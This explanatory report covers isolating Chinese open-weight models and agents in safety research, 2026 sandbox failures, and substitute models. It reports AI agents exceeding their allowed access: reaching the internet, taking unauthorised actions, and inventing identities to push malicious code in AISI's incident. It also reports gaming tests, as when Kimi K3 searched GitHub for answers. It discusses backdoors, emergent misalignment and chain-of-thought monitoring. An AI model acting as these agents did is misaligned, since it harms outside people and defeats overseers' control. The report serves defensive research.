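The safest rule is to block every outgoing connection except the few that the experiment needs. Agents often try to install software during a task, so the laboratory has to prepare local copies of whatever they might need. This can take a lot of time, and the agent will fail some tasks because a package is missing.

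The local copy should be read-only. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI's agents for weeks used the company's internal system for distributing software as a message board to share credentials and assignments.

**Logging.** Logs of an agent's actions should go to a machine the agent can't reach, so that it can't alter them. Someone or something also has to read the logs, and a commercial monitoring product may miss suspicious activity. When AISI had AI agents probe a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of their activity, and a more advanced one caught some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

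Text and tables of numbers are fairly safe to take out of the isolated environment if nobody executes them. Researchers need to review code before running it anywhere else, and they should open a model's answers as plain text because some programs automatically load links in documents.

An experiment can record more data than people can review. For every token, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model produces 4,096 activation values in each of 36 layers, or about 0.3 megabytes in total. Recording them for 5,000 answers of 200 tokens each would fill roughly 300 gigabytes. The researchers would do better to analyse the activations on the isolated machine and take out only the scores.

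### An interpretability run without a network

Consider the team training a probe to recognise dishonest answers from Qwen3. It could arrange the work like this:

1. On an ordinary computer, download a fixed version of the official weights, the loading software and the test questions. Check the hashes.
2. Copy everything to an external drive, then to a machine with its network cable removed and wireless switched off. Check the hashes again.
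3. Run a script that feeds in the questions and records the answers and activations. The model has no tools and cannot choose which files to write.
4. Train and test the probe on the same machine.
5. Take out the probe's scores and a sample of answers as plain text.
6. Erase the machine before anyone uses it for something else.

On an isolated machine, malicious code in the loader or the template could not communicate with the outside, and a backdoor in the model itself could change only the answers and activations. The main drawback is inconvenience, since the team can't work from home and has to carry over any forgotten software package on a drive.

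A team that rents its computers can't physically disconnect them from the network. It can copy the files in first, then set the cloud provider's firewall to block outgoing traffic. This gives most of the benefit of disconnecting, but it depends on the firewall being configured correctly.

### An agent experiment with simulated services

Suppose another team wants to test whether a Qwen agent will hide its mistakes when it repairs software. The test needs more preparation because the agent must have tools.

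The model runs on one machine, which receives and returns text. The tools run on a separate virtual machine that holds a copy of the software to be repaired. A control program passes messages between the two, and the virtual machine has no other connection. The program that scores the agent runs outside the virtual machine, so the agent can't rewrite its own score.

The agent also needs services to interact with, so the team can set up a mock email server, a mock code-sharing site, and passwords that work only inside the test. A simple version might take a few days to build. The simulated corporate network on which UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 was much larger. Their published assessment describes that network but not how the institutes isolated the model.

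Before the first run, the team should try to reach an outside website from inside the virtual machine and confirm that the attempt fails. It should also limit each run's length and set the run to stop automatically if the agent tries something prohibited. Afterwards, the team should save the logs and delete the machine.

The control program also has to be set up carefully. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for its free testing software Inspect, explains that tool calls run inside this program by default. The built-in tool for typing commands runs them in an isolated environment instead, but a researcher who writes a new tool has to make it do the same.

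Harmless behaviour in a simulated office is also limited evidence of how an agent would behave in a real one. The agent may behave differently if it recognises that its surroundings are fake, and a backdoor triggered by a real company's files would not activate in the simulation.

### DoorDash and published practice

DoorDash, for example, has used a Chinese model for real work. According to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*, DoorDash said in public statements that it used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 for lower-level tasks in an internal code-review system and sent harder ones to an American model. Two House committees later cited those statements. DoorDash said this arrangement performed better and cost less than its earlier one.

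DoorDash checks hashes and file formats to protect itself from altered copies of the model. Its policy of distrusting the model's proposed actions would also help against a planted backdoor, because another check must approve each action. The company says it also relies on "overlapping guardrails" (quoted in Uren, 2026).

But a code reviewer can do harm by failing to report a flaw. If a backdoor made Kimi overlook one kind of security hole, Kimi would propose no suspicious action and its report would look normal. DoorDash would catch the problem only if a person or another model checked the same code. The company's overlapping guardrails may include such a check, but Uren's column doesn't list them.

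Safety organisations can use much of AISI's work for free. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their users, replaced its own testing software with AISI's Inspect after a three-month trial. AISI quotes Apollo as saying features such as secure agent environments would have taken it months to build. Other government institutions use the same tools, and AISI has released an open guide to building an evaluation team's infrastructure.

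### Containment failures in 2026

Three American laboratories, among the best-funded in the world, failed to contain their agents in the summer of 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet from test environments and broke into real companies' systems, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

The causes differed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out, while Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

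AISI had its own incident in July, which its *Incident Report* describes in unusual detail. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

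AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so their use of it was not an escape. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, and errors in some of the task instructions made the exercise seem impossible. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, but they are more informative about isolation. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but the open connection let the agents affect people outside the test.

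Deleting the machines would not have undone everything, because one agent had left accounts and messages on a public website, where later agents found and used them. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring not designed for the experiment, and then stopped every run within an hour. AISI now plans to require a reason for any internet access and to monitor these tests as they happen.

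#### The Kimi K3 report

The Chinese case is milder than many headlines suggested. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills when the model found it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub. It downloaded the test's public files and searched them for the answers, but it did not attack anyone.

AISI did not take part in the test, though reports often describe the incident as an escape from an AISI test environment, a description Ding and Anderson repeated in November. Frontier had built the test with Inspect, and an AISI spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2026) that the problems came from how the company chose to configure it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports Frontier's statement that it did not intend to allow internet access. Both statements can be true, since a setting can allow a connection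 the user did not intend.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that Kimi lacks the internal restraint of other models. The incident is weak evidence for that. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cyber exercises sometimes tried to cheat, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Singer's stronger point is that anyone can already download Kimi K3, whereas most of the American models in these incidents were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered.

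The leak also ruined the experiment, because a high score would have measured Kimi's ability to find the answers online. Even researchers with no worries about China therefore have a reason to check the network settings.

#### What the failures mean for a planted backdoor

Nobody has attributed any of these incidents to a planted backdoor. AISI thinks its agents were mainly trying to complete a hard task, and using models from another country would not have changed that. A laboratory therefore needs to contain any capable agent, regardless of who made it.

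The failures weaken the assumption, made in the earlier worked example, that isolation stops 90% of the harm an agent with a backdoor could do. That figure may be fair for a small Qwen model on a machine without a network, since the model has little skill at breaking out and nothing to connect to. It is harder to believe for a model like Kimi K3 in an environment that a busy researcher configured once and never tested. Axios reported one such lapse, in which the security company Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails during a laboratory test and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials.

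### Harm that passes through isolation

Isolation can't correct a biased grader's scores, which researchers have to take off the machine to use. The same is true of code.

Isolation can stop a model from leaking passwords or opening network connections, but sabotage can still happen through the code the model writes. Suppose a student is building a probe to detect lies, and she asks an offline copy of Qwen to write the program that divides her data into training and test examples. Qwen includes a subtle fault that also puts some test examples in the training set. The probe then seems to detect lies 95% of the time when the true figure is 70%, and she reports the wrong number in her paper.

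She could catch this fault by randomly shuffling the "honest" and "dishonest" labels before the program divides the data, then retraining the probe. The probe should then be right about half the time. A much higher score would mean that answers had probably leaked from the test set into the training set. The check takes minutes and works whether the fault came from a backdoor, an ordinary error by the model or her own mistake.

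Other results need other checks, such as grading a sample by hand or repeating the main finding on an unrelated developer's model. Someone who understands the code needs to review it before it runs with real credentials. In AISI's incident, a careful volunteer stopped the malicious code, and the institute admits that several cases were close calls.

### What a small academic group can afford

Most of the file precautions take almost no time, and the time-consuming ones apply mainly to agents. The times below are rough estimates for a group with one experienced programmer.

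| Precaution | What it mainly stops | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Official source, fixed version, hash | Copies that a stranger altered | Under an hour |
| Format without commands, no repository code | Malicious code in the download | Minutes, unless the model is very new |
| Template comparison | Instructions hidden by a redistributor | Minutes |
| Disconnected machine | Leaks during offline work | About a day, then slower updates |
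| Fresh virtual machine, false credentials, blocked traffic | Damage by an agent outside the test | Several days the first time |
| Live monitoring | Misbehaviour that continues for hours or days | Staff time during every run |
| Realistic simulated network | The need to use real services | Weeks of specialist work |

A doctoral student with a small Qwen model and one graphics card can manage the first four in a day or two, and her group could probably manage the fifth with free software such as Inspect.

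Live monitoring is harder, since a few students can't watch an agent all night. They can reduce the need for it by keeping runs short, blocking internet access, and running agents only when someone is there to stop them. If the experiment needs the open internet or a realistic company network, the group would do better to work with an organisation that already has a monitored environment than to build a weak one itself.

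## What safety research would lose, and which models could replace the Chinese ones

A group that can't afford those precautions, or whose funder forbids Chinese models, would have to switch to a substitute. It could lose a few days of work or most of a research programme, depending on why it chose the Chinese model. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety papers depend on Chinese models, so any estimate of the total loss has to combine download figures, surveys of AI research in general and evidence from individual projects.

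### How much researchers use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama. Its lead is even larger among adapted models. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

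These figures are weak evidence about safety research, because they don't distinguish a university laboratory from a start-up. They also count every request for a model file as a download. Automatic software tests therefore inflate the totals for small models, while a laboratory that keeps its own copy may count only once, however often it runs the model. (China's lead is also one of Lambert's main arguments in his campaign for American open models.)

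In the CSET study *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) found much less use of Qwen than of Llama or Mistral. They searched for papers that named one of eight model families in the title or abstract, then checked which of them needed the weights. Of the 258 matches, 108 were for Llama, 66 for Mistral and only 17 for Qwen. But the papers date from 2019 to 2024, mostly before the Chinese models became popular, and the search covered only the first two generations of Qwen and left out DeepSeek.

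Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) is a newer but much cruder count, which a computer program produced without human review. It reports that 1.92% of AI papers from July and August 2026 mentioned Llama in the title or abstract, compared with 1.30% for Qwen. A paper can mention a model without using it, and many papers use a model without naming it in the abstract, so the count is at most weak evidence that Llama still matters more in research than the download figures suggest.

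Recent experiments on backdoors, and on traits that pass from one model to another, are closer to the work in question. Ten papers on such experiments (by Bullwinkel, Draganov, Dubiński, Haselhorst, Hughes, Magistrali, Mansurov, Sumit, Xue, Zhan and their colleagues) used Qwen or a DeepSeek model built on it. At least seven also used a model from an American developer. Ten papers on related subjects are not a representative sample, but they suggest that a ban would more often take away one of a team's models than its only one.

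### Popular alternatives at each size

Researchers usually choose a model size first, because their graphics cards limit what they can run. The table shows the most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026, taken from Lambert and Brand's lists.

| Parameters | Top Chinese model | Top non-Chinese model | Chinese models in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 108 million | Gemma 3 1B, 36.5 million | 4 |
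| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B, 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B, 68.6 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B, 133.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B, 152.4 million | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B, 37.6 million | gpt-oss-20b, 68.3 million | 5 |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B, 15.3 million | Llama 3.1 70B, 21.6 million | 5 |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B, 4.4 million | gpt-oss-120b, 37.8 million | 5 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1, 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B, 20.6 million | 8 |

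A non-Chinese model leads in four of the seven size classes, so a group can nearly always find a widely used non-Chinese model of roughly the right size. Chinese models are most dominant at 1–5 billion parameters, where students with one graphics card often work, and above 250 billion.

But many of the alternatives are old. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) reports that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family even though Meta had stopped updating and supporting it. The best Chinese open models have scored higher than the best American ones since late 2024, according to Lambert and Brand, whose figures run to January 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came close to retaking the lead.

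### Emergent misalignment and Qwen's coding model

Research on emergent misalignment, which CrowdStrike suggested as the cause of R1's weaker code, shows what a Chinese model can contribute and how soon others can replace it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

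Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's internals, so Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models from Alibaba and Mistral. Of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B behaved most like GPT-4o, although it misbehaved much less often. It was useful because it wrote good code, was small enough for a university group to fine-tune, and had a licence that let anyone publish altered copies.

Turner and colleagues soon made the experiment less dependent on Qwen. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. These produced a stronger effect, which appeared in Llama and Gemma models as well as Qwen. The researchers also used Qwen's range of sizes to show that a model with only half a billion parameters could become misaligned in this way.

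A laboratory that banned Qwen in early 2025 would have lost the open model that best reproduced the original result. A laboratory starting on the same subject now could use Llama or Gemma, and would mainly lose the ability to compare its measurements directly with those made on Qwen.

### What R1 made visible

R1 was useful to researchers because it was a strong reasoning model whose full chain of thought anyone could read. At the time, OpenAI showed users only summaries of its model's reasoning. Safety researchers want to know whether a chain of thought accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, because a monitor that reads it might catch the model planning something harmful.

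Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 mentioned using the hint in 39% of those cases, compared with 25% for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

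That experiment required only R1's text, which any company that hosts the model could supply. The interpretability company Goodfire needed the weights because it trained sparse autoencoders on R1's activations and then tried to steer the model by changing those activations. It reported that steering worked poorly until R1 had finished the stock phrase that usually begins its reasoning.

DeepSeek also published R1's base model and R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Researchers can compare both with R1 to see which behaviors came from which stage of training.

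Two American families now offer much of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models show their full reasoning, and OpenAI says it put no direct training pressure on that reasoning so that researchers could study it, but it did not publish the base models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published OLMo 3's training data along with its base models, reasoning models and versions from several stages in between. OLMo 3 is arguably better than R1 for studying how reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning. Studies of R1 itself would still need R1, and OLMo 3 can't replace it in studies of very large models because its largest version has 32 billion parameters.

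### Interpretability tools that work on one model

Suppose a team finds a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that tends to accompany dishonest answers. The direction is a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each activation value in a layer. Llama 3.1 8B also has 4,096 values per layer, so the list would fit, but it wouldn't track dishonesty there. Each model's training began with different random numbers, so the 17th value in one has no particular relation to the 17th value in the other. The team would have to record Llama's activations and find the direction again.

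Directions can carry over between copies of the same model. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found one in a misaligned copy of Qwen2.5-14B. Removing it from the activations also reduced bad answers in other copies that they had trained on different data. A team building on this work with Qwen2.5-14B can start from that direction, but it would have to search for a new one if it switched to Gemma.

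Retraining a simple probe on a new model might take a day, but sparse autoencoders take far more computing power. To train *Gemma Scope* (2024), a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind used about 15% of the computing power it had used to train Gemma 2 9B. Few academic groups could afford that much computing for a new model.

The expense of training autoencoders is sometimes a reason to leave Qwen, because a team that wants ready-made ones would probably find more for Gemma. Google DeepMind has published a second collection for Gemma 3, which covers models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A team that has trained its own autoencoders on Qwen, however, would lose them by switching.

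### Results that hold only for Qwen

Even a laboratory with no concerns about Alibaba, Qwen's developer, has a scientific reason to use other models as well. Researchers have mostly studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on Qwen, and the method is supposed to work because it rewards correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of 500 competition problems rose by 21.4 percentage points even when the rewards were random.

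| What the researchers rewarded | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching incorrect labels | 24.1 points |
| Random answers | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 points |

The same false rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen's frequent use of computer code to work through mathematics problems, even when it cannot run the code. Qwen tends to do better on these problems when it writes code. Training raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%, even when the reward carried no information about which answers were right. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

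Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem from the same set and asked it to complete the text. It reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems that appeared after the model's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. When Wu and colleagues trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

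A safety team could easily make the same mistake. If it trained Qwen with a new reward meant to encourage honest reasoning, and Qwen's answers improved, the reward might have worked or it might have brought out something Qwen had already learned. Repeating the experiment on OLMo would help the team tell which had happened, especially since it could search OLMo's training data for the test questions.

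Using only Llama would not solve the problem, because other families have quirks too. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, testing any single family would have led to the wrong general conclusion about whether a small model needs a teacher to learn a backdoor. Repeating the main experiment on a second family roughly doubles the computation, but not necessarily the staff time if the team plans for two models from the start.

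### How the substitutes compare

The next table compares versions that researchers can already build on, which are not always a developer's newest. Qwen3 is there for comparison.

| Family | Parameters | Base weights | Training data | Licence | Interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6–235 billion | Most sizes | Undisclosed | Apache 2.0 | Some |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1–405 billion | Yes | Undisclosed | Meta's own | Many for the 8B model |
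| Gemma 3 | 0.27–27 billion | Yes | Undisclosed | Google's own | Extensive |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Yes, with intermediate versions | Published | Apache 2.0 | Some |
| gpt-oss | 20 and 120 billion | No | Undisclosed | Apache 2.0 | Few |
| Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | 30 and 120 billion | Yes | Largely published | Nvidia's own | Few |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets people alter and republish a model for almost any purpose. Meta's and Google's licences also allow research, but they set conditions on use that a team must pass on when it publishes a fine-tuned version.

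Base weights matter because a base model has learned only to continue text. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's dishonesty came from its later training as an assistant needs a version from before that training. The gpt-oss models are among the more capable in the table, but they can't be used for such studies because OpenAI has not released their base weights.

Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia, is a promising substitute for larger experiments. Lambert and Brand found that 60 days after release, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron had about 11 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked earlier model of similar size had at the same age. But Nemotron 3 combines the usual transformer design with one called Mamba, which handles earlier text differently, so some interpretability methods developed for ordinary transformers would need changes to work on it.

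Meta's Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, are newer options. A new model may be more capable, but researchers have had less time to publish tools and results for it, and safety teams often choose a model for those.

The newest Chinese models may still be ahead at some sizes. On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. The model beat Inkling2 Mini, a non-Chinese model of similar size, on most benchmarks, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*, a Chinese technology news report based on Alibaba's announcement. Independent tests on new questions would be better evidence, given what Wu and colleagues found about an earlier Qwen.

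### What could move cheaply and what could not

New projects could usually switch at low cost. A team planning to train a probe for dishonest answers, or to plant a flaw in an 8-billion-parameter model, can start with Llama, Gemma or OLMo and lose little beyond some convenience. If the team already has working code for Qwen, adapting it and checking that the new model behaves sensibly might take two weeks. For a researcher paid $100,000 a year, that is about $4,000 of time, half the switching cost in the earlier worked example.

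A half-finished project would lose more. Suppose a doctoral student has spent a year measuring how a planted backdoor changes across six sizes of Qwen3. Gemma 3 has five sizes, but none larger than 27 billion parameters. Llama would give her a wider range only if she combined models from two releases, which Meta trained differently. If the effect then changed between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, she couldn't tell whether size or training had caused it. With either replacement, she would also have to repeat all her earlier measurements.

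Three kinds of work could hardly move at all:

- Checking published results about Qwen or DeepSeek, which requires the same weights.
- Studying the Chinese models themselves, including their censorship, the weaker code CrowdStrike found in R1, and any hidden backdoors.
- Studying the most capable open-weight agents. A smaller American model might be too weak to attempt the behaviour in question, such as a long cyberattack or a sustained attempt to deceive a monitor.

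The third is the most serious loss for research on future risks. The House committees themselves found no American open-weight model that matched the Chinese ones on price and quality, and researchers using a closed model through an API could not check its activations to see whether it represented its behavior as deceptive. However, a planted backdoor could do more damage in this work than in most other research.

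Universities would lose more than companies that develop closed models, because staff at those companies can examine their own models. Miller and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the papers in their sample that needed open weights had an author at an academic institution, though this may partly be because companies publish less of their research.

### Limits from the Chinese side

Chinese companies could also choose to stop releasing open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of its largest models again with Qwen 3.8. He thinks Alibaba probably kept that version of Qwen 3.6 closed for commercial reasons. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it gains when customers use a model on its servers.

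Alibaba closed its flagship again with Qwen4-Max in November 2026 but promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed within weeks under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a compressed copy can run on a single graphics card. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026), published on Hugging Face, presented the release as one for people's own devices. If Alibaba keeps its flagships closed but continues to release smaller models openly, most offline interpretability work will be unaffected, because university groups could rarely run the flagship.

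Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These changes should make the models less useful to criminals, but a team studying how an open-weight agent carries out a cyberattack might learn more from the older Kimi K3.

#### The draft export rules

The Chinese government may restrict releases as well. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of three conditions:

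1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

No Chinese model released by 20 October seems to have met the first condition. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it required. Four models met the second condition, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

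The third condition is the hardest to predict, because the ranking could be for performance, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use the model, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. A small Qwen model far from the frontier might therefore need a licence if it is popular enough. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which would apply only to models trained on "important data", a broad legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

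The draft restricts open releases less than these conditions suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release. For new exports involving open-source AI, the government plans simpler procedures such as automatic licensing. The law firm still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December, after public comment had closed.

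Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, and this requirement lasts until the final rules take effect. Which activities they have to register is still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Registration has not stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the process for releasing models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with Chinese state television.

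According to the same account, the proposed restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. If the final rules kept leading models' weights in China, Western researchers could still use the hosted service, but could not run a new model offline or examine its activations.

In August, Webster expected officials to restrict open releases only when the security risks outweighed the economic and reputational benefits and couldn't be reduced in other ways. He thought a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might change their view. A Western laboratory can't predict such an event, so a research plan that depends on the next large Chinese model being open is risky even if no Western government restricts its use.

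### Old models and future ones

Laboratories can keep using the weights they already have, unless their own rules forbid it. The draft's exemption for public technology suggests that the Chinese government isn't trying to recall old models.

Researchers can keep using a model for years after its release. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 papers that mentioned GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and found that 49 needed its weights. Tang and colleagues' 2026 study of subliminal learning used Pythia, a model family from 2023. A model's age matters little for studying how it stores a fact or how a backdoor survives fine-tuning, as long as it shows the behaviour.

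Research on new abilities would suffer first if the supply of future models stopped. Researchers can't learn from a 2025 model whether a 2028 agent will recognise that it is being tested, or hide its reasoning from a monitor. American developers could fill that gap by releasing the weights of more capable models. Otherwise, outside researchers would increasingly have to study the internals of models several years behind those in use.

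A laboratory can prepare for this by saving official copies now, together with the software that runs them. R1 is roughly 700 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. Base models and versions from the middle of training should come first, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from the finished assistant.
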